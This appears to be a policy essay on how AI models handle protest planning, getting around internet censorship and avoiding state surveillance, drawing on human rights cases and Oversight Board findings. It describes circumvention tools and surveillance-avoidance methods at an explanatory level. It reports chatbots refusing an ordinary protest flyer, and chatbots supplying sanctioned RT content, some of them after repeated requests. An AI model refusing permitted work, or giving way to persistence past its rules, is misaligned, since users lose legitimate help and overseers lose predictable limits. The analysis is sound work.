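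| A march the police have banned | The same help, plus the penalties and how to challenge the ban | The ban addresses a specific danger, such as a bridge that cannot hold the crowd |
| A road blockade | A short blockade with a lane for ambulances | It would trap people, stop emergency vehicles or go on indefinitely |
| A sit-in that accepts arrest | Training in staying non-violent, legal observers and the likely charges | Participants plan to fight the police, or don't know they could be arrested |
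| Publishing officials' home addresses | Office addresses, official phone lines and public appearances | The home is an official residence that is also a seat of government |
| Bringing weapons | Goggles, helmets, first aid and ways to calm a confrontation | The object is not for use as a weapon, such as a ceremonial item that people normally carry |

The model should say plainly that the march is banned, because people who respond to the flyer could be arrested. It should also ask what reason the police gave. If they banned the march because a bridge on the planned route is unsafe, the most useful help is to suggest a new route.

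The difficulty with a blockade is deciding how much disruption other people should have to bear. Police may generally disperse a peaceful crowd that blocks traffic only if the disruption is "serious and sustained". Blocking one junction for an hour probably doesn't meet that standard, but closing the main road to a hospital for a week does. Some developers may prefer to give only general information about blockades because the disruption affects strangers, but the organizer may then go ahead without leaving a lane for ambulances.

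When protesters at a sit-in accept arrest, most of the risk falls on people who have chosen it, provided they know what it is. An arrest that leads to a fine in the permissive capital could lead to years in prison in the restrictive one, so the model should explain this before it helps to recruit anyone. On private property, the owner's interests also count, and the Committee considers whether the public normally has access and whether the protesters could make their point another way. The ministry's lobby is therefore an easier case than a private clinic's waiting room.

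The Committee doesn't discuss publishing home addresses. Its most relevant points are that states may protect the rights of people outside the assembly and that regular night-time protests can seriously affect residents. A stronger reason to refuse is the danger of attacks like those in Nepal, where crowds burned politicians' homes. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the permanent ban of an account that had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. Publishing an address makes other people's threats easier to carry out, even though it is not itself a threat. The protesters lose little by demonstrating at the minister's office instead.

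The Committee does not treat every object that resembles a weapon as proof of violent intent. Whether carrying one is violent depends on local law and custom, any evidence of intent, and the risk the object creates. Helmets and gas masks are not necessarily a sign of violence either. These rules are for judging people already in the crowd, whereas an organizer who asks a model to add "bring bats" to a flyer has supplied the evidence of intent. According to the Oversight Board, Meta removed all calls to bring weapons anywhere in the UK only while it had temporarily classified the country as high-risk, from August 6 to 20, 2024. A developer doesn't need to limit refusals to periods of unrest, because a peaceful organizer loses nothing if the model won't tell people to bring bats.

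### Swapping the cause

The Committee says that states must let participants choose their message, and that restrictions must in principle not depend on that message or on the participants' relationship with the authorities. A developer can test whether its model meets the same standard by giving it requests that involve the same conduct and differ only in the cause.

Suppose 400 people with twenty marshals want to walk from the main station to a ministry in two weeks. They might want to demand the health minister's resignation, thank the minister for reforming the hospitals, call for fewer visas for foreign workers, or call for the closure of the coal plants. Whatever the cause, a model should give them the same quality of route and marshal plan and an equally forceful flyer. Any comparison of its responses should include tone and warnings, since a model may help every group but lecture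 only those it was trained to treat as distasteful. The Oversight Board found a similar inconsistency when it tested models on different leaders. Some cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders when asked for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping, but wrote one criticizing Donald Trump.

The test reveals more when the tactic is contested. If a model plans a one-hour road blockade for climate activists, it should do the same for opponents of immigration, and both plans should keep a lane open for ambulances.

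Protests are comparable only if their targets and surroundings are also similar. A march on the immigration ministry is comparable to a march on the health ministry, but not to a march on a hotel where asylum seekers are sleeping. During the UK riots, a model should have refused to plan a march on such a hotel, because crowds were attacking the people inside. It should also have refused to plan a march on the homes of any other group under attack that week, including government supporters.

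Article 20 is an exception to neutrality because whether it applies depends on the message. An anti-immigration flyer can demand an end to all work visas, even though many people would find that offensive, but it can't urge readers to drive a particular nationality out of the neighborhood. The Board similarly protects controversial opinions about immigration that contain neither dehumanizing language nor a call for violence.

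Hostility from opponents is a poor reason to refuse, whether drivers may attack climate protesters or counterdemonstrators may attack an anti-immigration march. The Committee says that a likely hostile reaction generally doesn't justify restricting an assembly, and that the state must protect the people taking part. A model can help by planning exits and suggesting that the organizers talk to the police where that is safe.

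Officials may force people to attend pro-government rallies, a problem that other marches rarely raise. The Committee says nobody may be compelled to join an assembly. A model should therefore refuse to write a memo threatening to dismiss civil servants who stay home, and it should also refuse to help an anti-government strike committee threaten workers in the same way. Support for armed forces facing protesters is harder to judge. Meta's *Pro-Iranian Government Posts* describes a case before the Board that includes a January 2026 video of what appears to be a convoy of Iranian security personnel, with a caption pledging to sacrifice for the regime. Meta found no breach of its misinformation policy and left the post up. Such a caption could be loyalty or intimidation, depending largely on what the convoy was going to do.

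### Telling a peaceful organizer from a violent one

A developer might object that the model can't tell who is asking, since a violent organizer can describe a peaceful march and send a request identical to a peaceful organizer's. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Opus 4 declined to make a protest flyer partly because such material could "be used in ways I cannot predict or control". The Board cautions that a model's stated reasons do not reliably explain its behavior, but the worry is reasonable. Meta raised the same concern in its response to the Iranian decision, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, citing its "limited ability to know someone's intent". It still agreed to allow the slogan in Iran, accepting that the words alone were unlikely to put anyone at risk.

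The Committee tells police to presume that an assembly is peaceful unless they have credible evidence otherwise, even though they, like a model, can't be sure what people intend. A developer that refused everyone it could not verify would reverse that presumption, and nearly all the people it turned away would probably be planning something ordinary.

The model can judge most requests without information about who is asking. A flyer does little to help a violent group, since anyone can post a time and a place. A plan for marshals helps such a group even less, because marshals make violence harder. Help that would add to the danger, such as a list of home addresses or advice on what to throw, is usually recognizable from the request itself. A policy based on what the help could do will therefore get most cases right without requiring guesses about motives.

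Some requests remain ambiguous, such as an organizer asking for side streets that bypass a police line. The route could help frightened people get home or help a crowd reach the asylum seekers' hotel. A model has an advantage here over a social media company, which can remove, label or demote a post but usually sees it only once it is finished. The model can ask where the route should end, or plan only routes that lead away from the confrontation. The organizer could lie about the destination, but would then get a route to the place they named, such as the railway station, rather than to the hotel.

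A peaceful organizer can also lose control of a crowd, as the organizers in Nepal say they did. The Committee would hold organizers responsible for damage they did not directly cause only in exceptional cases, where they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. That seems a fair standard for a developer as well. Under it, comparing two slogans days before a riot would not count against a model, but helping to advertise a gathering outside a hotel after a night of arson would.

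The model can apply that standard only if it has information about the arson. Without access to current news, it would have only a time, a place and a hashtag to judge by, and Meta's experts misjudged the Newcastle post even with the news available to them. Developers could tighten their rules temporarily during riots, as Meta did in the UK, although the Board found that Meta acted only after all three posts under review had appeared. Developers would also need their own evidence of violence before doing so, because the government of the restrictive capital would call the march on the health ministry a riot too.

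## Helping people get around internet censorship

Unlike the march organizer, the student who wants to open a blocked news site is asking a mostly technical question. Judging the answer requires knowing something about how blocking works and which tools get around which blocks.

### How a network blocks a site

To open a web page, a phone first looks up the site's numerical address on a domain name server. It then connects to that address and, in the opening exchange, usually sends the site's name again without encryption. The encrypted page arrives after that. A censor can interfere at any of these steps or cut the connection entirely.

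The easiest way to block a website is to falsify or remove its entry in the domain name system, which translates site names into numerical addresses. In February 2026 Russia removed YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp and major foreign news outlets from its national domain name system, so phones that relied on it received a reply that these sites did not exist. *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026), a guide by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, found that this changed little, because the regulator, Roskomnadzor, had already blocked most of the sites in other ways and users could switch to a foreign domain name server in their settings.

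A network can also refuse connections to addresses on a blocklist. This often blocks unrelated sites, because many sites share an address. The targeted service can also evade the block by changing addresses. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, the app kept switching addresses. Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, blacklisted millions of addresses belonging to cloud companies such as Amazon before it gave up.

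Russia then turned to inspecting traffic. Under a 2019 law, every internet provider must install filtering boxes that only Roskomnadzor controls. The boxes can recognize a particular app or tool by its traffic pattern, wherever it connects, and slow it down or stop it. The budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion rubles for filtering, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). A telecoms source told the newspaper Kommersant that the boxes can't always handle the volume of traffic and blocked sites sometimes become reachable.

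The bluntest method of censorship is a shutdown. Mobile internet in central Moscow was out for nearly three weeks in March 2026. During shutdowns, Russia allows access only to services on a whitelist. The list began in September 2025 with 57 websites, including state media, banks and the state messenger Max. Unlike a blacklist, a whitelist also blocks anything the censor has overlooked.

### What each tool hides, and from whom

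| Tool | How it gets past a block | Who can still see what | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another domain name server | Looks up the address somewhere the censor doesn't control | The network sees the address and usually the site's name; the new server sees every lookup | Address blocks and traffic inspection |
| Proxy | Fetches the page on the user's behalf | The network sees a connection to the proxy; the proxy's operator sees which sites the user visits | The censor blocks the proxy's address |
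| VPN | Encrypts the device's traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere | The network can often tell that someone is using a VPN; the VPN company can see which sites they visit | Recognizable traffic, blocked servers, apps missing from the store |
| Tor | Passes traffic through three volunteer relays, so that no one relay knows both the user and the site | The network can see that someone is using Tor | The relays are publicly listed and easy to block; pages load slowly |
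| Tor bridge | Enters Tor through an unlisted relay | The network sees a connection to an unfamiliar address | The censor finds the bridge or recognizes the traffic |
| Disguised traffic | Makes a VPN or Tor connection look like ordinary browsing or a video call | The VPN company or Tor relays see the same as before | The censor learns to recognize the disguise, or allows only a whitelist |

A student who uses a VPN has to trust the VPN company instead of the network. This makes the student safer if the company is reputable and keeps no records, but less safe if the VPN is a free app of unknown ownership. None of these tools hides users from a site where they log in under their own name.

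Circumvention tools can stop working within a week. In late 2025, reports spread that Russia had blocked VLESS, one of the most advanced circumvention protocols, and most VPN companies sent their customers new settings in response. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) describes Russians who keep several VPNs installed and may still find that none works on a given day.

The censor can also enlist the sites people want to use. The Russian government told more than 20 large internet companies, including Yandex and the country's biggest bank, to block anyone using a VPN from April 15, 2026. The companies were to compare the user's address with lists of known VPN servers and have their apps look for signs of a VPN. Mediazona expected limited results, partly because Android lets users exempt chosen apps from the VPN. The student could read the foreign site through the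 VPN and use the banking app without it.

No tool in the table helps when the phone has no connection. The alternatives are a satellite link, a foreign SIM card near a border, or material saved beforehand. A model is therefore most useful before a shutdown, when it can suggest installing more than one tool and downloading maps and articles.

Swissinfo quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that more than half of Russians don't know how to use a VPN, although the same article cites a Levada Center figure that nearly 40% turned to VPNs after the authorities began slowing YouTube in July 2024. A patient explanation in plain language is a real help to people who don't know how to use one.

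### What the law allows in late 2026

Russia lets individuals use VPNs but penalizes many of the people who help them. Since November 2017, VPN companies have had to block the same sites that Russian networks block, and Roskomnadzor can have a company's service blocked if it refuses. Restrictions on information followed in 2018, when Roskomnadzor barred internet providers from mentioning workarounds on the notice that tells customers a site is blocked. An order in force since March 1, 2024 lets it block any page that explains how to reach banned sites, advocates circumvention tools or offers them for sale, according to The Moscow Times' *What should Russians do if VPNs are banned* (2024). In July 2024 the agency drafted a further order covering scientific and technical information about VPNs that give access to banned sites, www1.ru (2024) reported.

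Fines followed in September 2025. An individual who advertises a VPN can be fined 50,000 to 80,000 rubles (about $620 to $990) and a company up to 500,000, according to Meduza's *Putin signs law penalizing online searches for content deemed extremist* (2025). A company that owns a VPN and defies Roskomnadzor can be fined up to 1 million rubles (www1.ru, 2025). The same package sets fines of 3,000 to 5,000 rubles for deliberately searching for "extremist" material, with or without a VPN.

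Using a VPN is still legal in Russia but can count against someone in a criminal case. Global Voices' *Users in Russia could be punished for searching the internet* (2025) quotes a lawmaker as saying that people could use VPNs for any legal purpose, but that using one to commit a crime would be an aggravating circumstance. CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026) reports that by October 2026 investigators were citing a VPN or auto-deleting messages as an argument for holding suspects in custody. A model that helps someone in Russia set up a VPN should mention these risks.

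The state also puts pressure on companies that distribute or host VPNs. Apple removes VPN apps from its Russian store almost every month, and argues that disobeying lawful orders might leave it unable to operate there. In the summer of 2026 the authorities barred Russian hosting companies from serving VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs*. In late October the government was also considering capping each person's use of foreign data, which would affect VPN users most because their traffic usually passes through servers abroad.

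China's rules are based on a 1996 regulation that requires international connections to go through state-approved channels. Police may warn people who use other channels and fine them up to 15,000 yuan. Since 2017 the industry ministry has also required businesses to get approval before running cross-border VPNs. Sellers face the harshest penalties, and in December 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years in prison for running a VPN business.

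Iran formally went further in February 2024, when its Supreme Council of Cyberspace banned the use of circumvention tools without a permit. Iranians had long relied on these tools to reach popular foreign platforms, so a very large number of ordinary people were now breaking the rule.

US sanctions forbid most trade with Iran, but General License D-2, which the Treasury Department issued in September 2022, allows companies to supply Iranians with software and services for communicating online, including VPNs and other anti-censorship tools. It doesn't require them to do so. Companies can apply for permission to supply tools that the license doesn't cover. The license doesn't mention chatbots, because the Treasury wrote it two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even so, sanctions are probably not a valid reason for a developer to refuse to explain a VPN to an Iranian, although the developer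 may have other legal reasons for not offering its product in Iran.

The Russian restrictions mainly target web pages, advertisers and service owners. It is unclear whether a chatbot's private answer to one person counts as a page or an advertisement, and a foreign developer may never have to argue the question in a Russian court. But a developer that wants to keep its chatbot available in Russia faces a choice similar to Apple's.

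### A page about VPNs reaches Strasbourg

Grégory Engels, a Russian-born German politician, helped found RosKomSvoboda, a website about online freedom, in 2012. One of its pages briefly described ways to get past filters, including VPNs, Tor, the "turbo" mode in web browsers, and online translation engines, which can fetch a blocked page to translate it. A chatbot asked how to open a blocked site would produce much the same list.

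In 2015 a prosecutor in southern Russia asked a court in Anapa to ban the page because readers could use the tools to find extremist material on an unrelated site. The court agreed without telling Engels about the case. Roskomnadzor then told him to delete the page or lose the whole website, and he deleted the page. A higher court rejected his appeal without addressing his arguments.

In European Court of Human Rights' *Engels v. Russia* (2020), the judges unanimously found that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and his right to an effective remedy, and awarded him €10,000. They gave two main reasons concerning freedom of expression:

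- **The law was too vague.** It let a court ban any online content without saying what kinds of content qualified, so no website owner could know in advance what was forbidden.
- **The procedure had no safeguards.** The court heard an internet provider in place of Engels, and nobody assessed what the block would do before ordering it.

The Russian court had justified the ban only by what some readers might do elsewhere. It had not found that the tools were illegal or that the page contained anything extremist. The Strasbourg court answered that such tools mainly serve legitimate purposes, including secure connections and faster loading, and that information technologies are "content-neutral". It compared suppressing information about these technologies to restricting printers and photocopiers because someone might copy an extremist pamphlet.

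This reasoning fits a chatbot's explanation of VPNs well, but the court did not decide whether a clearly written ban could be necessary and proportionate, because it found that this ban had no proper basis in law. It also did not adopt several campaign groups' argument that blocking information about VPNs could never be justified. Russia has since adopted rules aimed specifically at such information, which partly answers the objection about vagueness. Russia also left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the court can't review how it applies those rules today.

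The court decided three other Russian cases the same day. Voorhoof (2020), in *ECtHR*, says they involved blocks that hit other sites at the same address, blocks on a whole website because of one page or file, and wholesale blocks on media outlets. In all four cases, the block covered far more material than anyone had shown to be unlawful. That comparison is a useful test for other kinds of block, some of which are much narrower.

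### Blocks with a better claim

Many democracies now require some online services to check users' ages. Britain has required pornography sites to do so since July 2025. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that break the rule face penalties, but children and their parents do not. About half of US states have age-check laws for pornography, and the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in 2025. A VPN can often defeat these checks by making the user appear to be somewhere else.

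An adult in London may want to bypass a pornography site's age check because they don't trust the site with a scan of their passport. They can lawfully view the material, and the privacy concern is reasonable, so a model can explain how a VPN changes a user's apparent location and what the site could still learn about them. If the user says they are 14, the model should not help them bypass the check, because the law exists to protect users that young. It can still explain what a VPN is, since a 14-year-old may need that for homework or for safety on public Wi-Fi.

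Geoblocking, where a streaming service offers films only in certain countries, raises less serious issues. A subscriber who watches another country's catalog through a VPN usually breaks the service's terms and may lose the account. American law also forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but it is unsettled whether appearing to be in another country counts as breaking one. The harm to the rights holder is small, and the service can block VPN addresses itself. A model could reasonably explain the method and mention the terms, or decline to help break a contract, without doing much harm either way.

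Employers and schools own their networks and have good reasons to control them. An unapproved VPN on a company laptop can carry confidential files past the security team. Blocking a site also takes little away from an employee who can open it on their own phone. The best response to that employee is to suggest using a personal device or asking for access. A student behind a national firewall has no such alternatives, and that matters more than whether a government or a company runs the filter. A school filter that blocks advice about abuse at home is harder to defend than a workplace block, particularly if the pupil has no other device.

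Sometimes the censor is a democratic government enforcing sanctions. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ban prohibits distributing the outlets' content but not reading it. Enforcement has been patchy, partly because the EU names the outlets but not their web domains, according to the researcher Pablo Maristany de las Casas, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Sanctioned Russian media still accessible in EU* (2025).

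Chatbots let people get around this ban without a VPN. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked several of them for the outlets' material in June and August 2026. The Insider reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, including links and verbatim excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but supplied it after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. RSF wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and take action over the other chatbots.

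RSF was also one of the groups that defended information about VPNs in the Engels case. The two positions are compatible because explaining a VPN gives a reader access to everything, while summarizing an RT article delivers one outlet's content. Still, RSF's demand goes too far if it would stop a chatbot from telling a researcher what RT said about a missile strike. A labeled summary with context is closer to reporting than to broadcasting, though it is uncertain whether EU law treats it that way.

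Blocks on child sexual abuse material have the strongest justification, because the content records a crime against a child and each viewing adds to the harm. Even a 2011 declaration by free-expression experts from the UN and three regional organizations, which the Strasbourg court quoted in Engels, called mandatory blocking of whole sites an "extreme measure" but gave protecting children from sexual abuse as an example of when it could be justified. A model should refuse any help with reaching such material, including help it would freely give someone else.

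### Tool, content or reason

These cases suggest that a policy could depend on the tool the user asks about, the content they want to reach, or the reason for the block.

A great advantage of deciding by the tool is that the tool is usually clear from the request. Most people who ask how Tor bridges work don't say why, and the Engels reasoning supports answering them. But a model that decides by the tool alone would give the same help to someone who has just said they are looking for abuse material.

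Looking at the content fixes that problem, but it can't explain why the 14-year-old and the adult should get different answers about the same site, or why an employee shouldn't bypass the company's filter to reach a harmless site. In those cases, the model has to consider why the block exists.

Official reasons for censorship are unreliable. Russia said it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram to fight phone fraud and shut down mobile internet because of Ukrainian drones, yet Mediazona notes that strikes continued in the south despite the shutdowns. Freedom House reports that Russia's Supreme Court labeled the "international LGBT movement" extremist in November 2023, which has made it easier to block websites. If a model accepted that label, it would refuse to help a gay teenager in Kazan find support.

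The most workable policy probably uses all three in order. The model explains circumvention tools by default, but refuses if the user reveals that they want content that would seriously harm someone else. If the content is harmless but the block may still be justified, as with a school filter or an age check, the model considers whom the block protects and what other access the user has. It can do this by applying the three-part test to the block, including whether the block is narrow enough. A block on one page of stolen medical records would probably pass, while a block on every independent news site would fail regardless of how the government describes it.

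The one real drawback of this order is that someone who wants abuse material but doesn't say so will get the general explanation, although public guides already offer it.

### From explaining a tool to running one

How far the model goes also matters. Suppose the student asks for progressively more help.

| Help | What the student gets | Position under Russian law | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | How VPNs and bridges work and what they hide | Roskomnadzor can block a web page with instructions | The explanation is out of date |
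| Recommending | The names of particular services | Promoting a VPN can bring a fine | The service is insecure or no longer works |
| Configuring | Settings for the student's own phone | Personal use is legal | A mistake exposes what the student is reading |
| Running a service | A server that lets classmates connect too | Owners must block banned sites or face fines | The classmates depend on the student's competence |

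The law in several countries makes similar distinctions. China fines users but has imprisoned sellers. Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored* reports that a couple in Germany faces prosecution and up to a year in prison for running a paid service that carried banned Russian television channels. When Science Feedback checked YouTube for its paper *European Union*, five videos explaining how to get around the same sanctions were online.

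Recommending a VPN can be riskier than helping someone configure one. A wrong setting usually produces an error message, but a dishonest VPN can expose everything the user does online. The model should explain how to judge a service, such as by checking who owns it and whether outside experts have audited it, and point to sources that track which services currently work. If it can search the web, it should also check its suggestions against current information.

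The request changes most when the user wants to run a service for other people, because their safety then depends on the result. Running a service also gives the request some collective-action potential, even if nobody plans to protest. A model can still help, as it would with any server, but it should ask who will use the service and explain what the operator could see and what the police could seize.

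An AI agent can take all of these steps itself. If it rents a server for the student, it leaves a payment record and a contract in the student's name. Russia plans to create a register of people who have run VPNs on servers in the country, and anyone listed would be barred from signing hosting contracts there for a year. The agent should therefore check with the student before renting a server, as it would before filing a march notice with the police.

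### When the chatbot is out of reach too

People who most need an explanation of how to get around censorship may be unable to reach an AI model to ask for it. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) used volunteers' network measurements from April 2026 to check where five web addresses for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini loaded. In China, every attempt to reach ChatGPT or Gemini failed, while Claude's address loaded in all 14 attempts. In Russia, all five addresses usually loaded, with problems in 3.8% to 8.1% of measurements. The samples are small, and the report found similar "interference" in Canada and Germany, so the Russian figures may reflect ordinary network faults. Voidly sells privacy tools, including a VPN, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

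Companies also withhold their products from some countries. Network measurements don't detect this, because a page can load even where people can't use the service. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left China, Russia and Iran off their lists of supported countries, so people there may need a VPN to use a chatbot that no censor has blocked.

A person in Moscow who asks ChatGPT about VPNs may well be using one already. They may want a backup before it stops working, or want to help their parents. Some of the people who ask will be relatives living abroad. Beginners without a VPN are more likely to use a domestic chatbot, which has to follow Russian law, or an open model that someone has downloaded for them. A downloaded model keeps working during an internet shutdown, but its information about particular services will be out of date.

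No published study appears to have tested how models answer requests for help with circumvention. The closest is *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), which sent the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 a list of 646 politically sensitive topics. One of them was "VPN", but the researchers asked the model to comment on it as a social issue in China rather than explain how to install one. RSF tested whether chatbots would supply blocked content, but did not ask them how to get past a block.

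A proper test would include requests for each level of help in the table, vary the country and the reason for the block, and check the advice on a censored network. Without that last check, a model that recommends a VPN that Russia blocked last year would score as helpful, even though the student still couldn't open the news site.

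## Helping people avoid state surveillance

A VPN can hide which news site the student reads, but it can't hide where a phone has been or whose face is in a photograph. A tenant who joins a march on city hall has to think about both. Advice on these subjects is riskier than advice on blocked websites, because the steps that stop the police from listing everyone at a march can also stop them from finding a person who stabbed someone there.

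### Where evasion ends and obstruction begins

Surveillance evasion keeps the authorities from learning something about a person. Obstruction interferes with a legitimate investigation, usually by destroying or altering evidence, lying to investigators or pressuring witnesses. Deleting a photograph can be either, depending mostly on whom the authorities are watching and when the person acts.

Mass monitoring collects information on everyone in a place or on a service, whether or not anyone suspects them, as when police request the records of every phone near a march. Targeted monitoring begins with a reason to suspect a particular person, and in many countries a judge has to approve it.

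Timing matters because people have no general duty to create records for the police. If the tenant leaves the phone at home, it creates no record of the route. But wiping the phone after the police have asked for it may deprive a court of evidence it needed, and many countries treat that as a crime in itself.

| | Before a record exists | Once a record exists |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of everyone | Leaving a phone at home: the model should help | Clearing out old chats as a habit: help, unless the user knows the police want them |
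| Investigation of a suspect | An assault suspect asks how to travel without being traced: refuse | Wiping a phone the police have asked for: refuse, and suggest a lawyer |

The bottom row assumes that the investigation is legitimate. In the restrictive capital, the police may name the organizer as a suspect when the only alleged crime is a peaceful march. The ICCPR does not justify this monitoring, even though it is targeted. Preventive advice, such as not keeping a list of marshals, is easy to defend there. Helping to destroy a list after the police demand it is harder to defend, because the organizer could face a second, more serious charge. Whether the model should help at that point depends on whose law it follows.

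### Rights to encryption and anonymity

In 2015 David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, reported to the Human Rights Council that encryption and anonymity give people the privacy they need to form and share opinions. He applied the three-part test to any restriction and concluded that blanket bans on encryption fail it. He accepted court-ordered decryption only case by case, for individuals rather than people en masse. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts and can't bind states, but a court has since reached similar conclusions.

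The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) arose from events in July 2017, when Russia's security service, the FSB, demanded information from Telegram that would let it decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram answered that the six were using "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and that it could comply only by building in a weakness that would affect every user. One Moscow court fined the company, and another ordered the app blocked.

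Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user in the Siberian city of Barnaul, challenged the demand with 34 other people. Russian courts told them it did not affect their rights. The Strasbourg judges disagreed and found three faults in the law behind it:

- **It covered everyone.** Messaging services had to store the contents of all messages for six months, and data about them for a year, without any suspicion.
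- **It gave the FSB direct access.** Officers needed a court's approval on paper but didn't have to show it to anyone before reading messages.
- **It required decryption.** Complying would probably weaken encryption for all users, including those who posed no threat.

The Court accepted that Russia was pursuing legitimate aims and that the right to private communication must sometimes yield to the prevention of crime. It objected to the law's reach and its lack of safeguards.

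Facial recognition raises the same concerns in public places. Nikolay Glukhin, the applicant in the European Court of Human Rights case *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), had ridden the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist. The figure's banner said the activist was facing up to five years for peaceful protests, according to Privacy International's *ECtHR rules Russian use of facial recognition illegal*. Police found images of the protest on a public Telegram channel during routine monitoring. Glukhin said they used facial recognition to identify him from screenshots, then gathered footage from the stations he had passed through. Several days later, he said, they used live facial recognition to find and arrest him. He was fined 20,000 rubles, about €200, for not notifying the authorities of his demonstration.

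The European Court of Human Rights found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It called the processing of his data "particularly intrusive", given that he had endangered nobody, and warned that using facial recognition this way could deter others from protesting. However, Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the judges did not rule out the technology itself. They required detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use.

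Both judgments limit what states may do and do not address what a company may help with. They still support a policy of helping by default, because they treat encryption as a legitimate protection and the identification of a harmless protester as a serious intrusion. The UN Human Rights Committee goes further in its general comment on assembly, saying that people at a peaceful assembly should be allowed to remain anonymous, including by covering their faces, unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest.

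### A phone, a group chat and some photographs

Suppose someone who plans to join the march on the health ministry asks a model how to keep a phone from showing that they were there, how to keep a group chat private, and how to post photographs without getting anyone into trouble. Nothing suggests violence, so the model should answer fully and explain the drawbacks of each measure.

A mobile network records which masts a phone connects to, and apps may keep a location history. Leaving the phone at home avoids both, but then a protester can't call for help or film the police. Someone who needs a phone can download a map beforehand, keep the phone switched off for most of the day, and turn off face and fingerprint unlocking, since an officer may be able to unlock the phone by holding it up to its owner's face.

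End-to-end encryption stops the network and the messaging company from reading a group chat, but an informer in the group or an officer holding an unlocked phone can still read it. A small group of people who know each other is therefore safer than a large one. The choice of app also matters, because Telegram's ordinary chats aren't end-to-end encrypted by default. Disappearing messages leave less to find on a seized phone, but in Russia they can count against a suspect, so the model should mention that risk to a user there.

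A photo file may record when and where it was taken, and the background can reveal the place even without that data. The model can explain how to remove the data and how to cover faces with solid blocks, since software can sometimes undo a blur. Glukhin's case began with pictures that appeared online, so it helps to ask people before posting photos of them. Originals that show police violence are worth keeping somewhere safe, because an edited copy is weaker evidence.

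Now suppose the same message ends by saying that, after the march, the user and three friends will wait outside a bar for the officer who beat up another friend last month. The three questions are the same, but each answer would now help four people attack someone and get away with it. The model should refuse all three and say why. It can still explain how to file a complaint against the officer, find a lawyer and preserve any video of the beating.

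This plan includes a target, a place and a time, so it is very different from angry talk. Someone who says the officer "deserves a taste of his own medicine" may only be venting, and the model can ask what they mean before deciding. Other details would change the answer.

| What the user adds | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| They were arrested at an earlier protest | Help, since an old arrest says little about this march |
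| They are hiding from a violent former partner who is a police officer | Help, and suggest specialist support |
| A fight broke out and the police have asked for their photographs | Explain how to get legal advice, but do not help delete or alter the photographs |
| They want to erase a shopkeeper's camera footage | Refuse, because the footage belongs to someone else and may be evidence |

If the police have asked for the photographs, a lawyer might help the user resist the demand. Deleting them could lead to a charge and destroy proof that the user was standing well away from the fight.

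### Whether the same advice helps criminals

Some attackers will keep their plans to themselves and receive the same help as everyone else. In Podchasov, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminals use encryption and that this can complicate investigations. It still rejected the decryption rule, partly because the police have other methods. The UN human rights office's 2022 report, which the court quoted, lists better-resourced traditional policing, undercover operations, metadata analysis, and international cooperation. Police can also often get evidence from an assault's victim and witnesses, even if the attacker avoided phone surveillance.

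The main consideration for a developer is uplift, meaning how much a model's answer helps an attacker beyond what they could find or work out themselves. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model how to keep a phone from revealing that they attended a march, and ten of them plan to hurt someone. Refusing everyone would deny advice to 9,990 people with legitimate reasons for asking, and would hinder only those attackers who wouldn't have found a public guide or thought of leaving the phone at home. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that a blanket refusal makes sense only if attackers are common among the people asking, or if the harm it prevents is great enough to outweigh everyone else's loss.

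Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, argues that a chatbot adds something even when the facts are available elsewhere, because it combines scattered information, adapts it to the user's situation and answers follow-up questions. Hussain makes this argument about people who build surveillance systems, but it applies equally to people who want to avoid them. A chatbot's advice on avoiding surveillance can therefore help both nervous first-time marchers and inexperienced attackers, and refusing to give it can leave protesters worse off.

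The balance between benefit and risk depends on how specific the help is. A general explanation of location records is useful to thousands of people and gives an attacker little help. A plan for approaching and leaving a particular house without passing a camera is useful to far fewer people, and a larger share of them may intend harm. The model has good reason to ask about the purpose before making such a plan, even if the user hasn't mentioned violence.

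### The conversation is also a record

A protester who asks a chatbot how to avoid leaving a trace creates a record of the question. Providers generally store account details, IP addresses and conversations, including uploaded photographs. Users can delete a chat, but the provider may keep a copy for some time. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted chats for several months because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case.

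Governments can obtain these records by demanding them. In 2025, US Homeland Security investigators looking into child sexual abuse material got a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over data on whoever had written certain ChatGPT prompts. The demand was targeted, approved by a judge and made in a serious criminal case, so it was much closer to what the Strasbourg court requires than the Russian system is. Public examples of governments demanding a peaceful protester's chatbot logs are hard to find. Such demands may be rare, or companies and governments may not have disclosed them.

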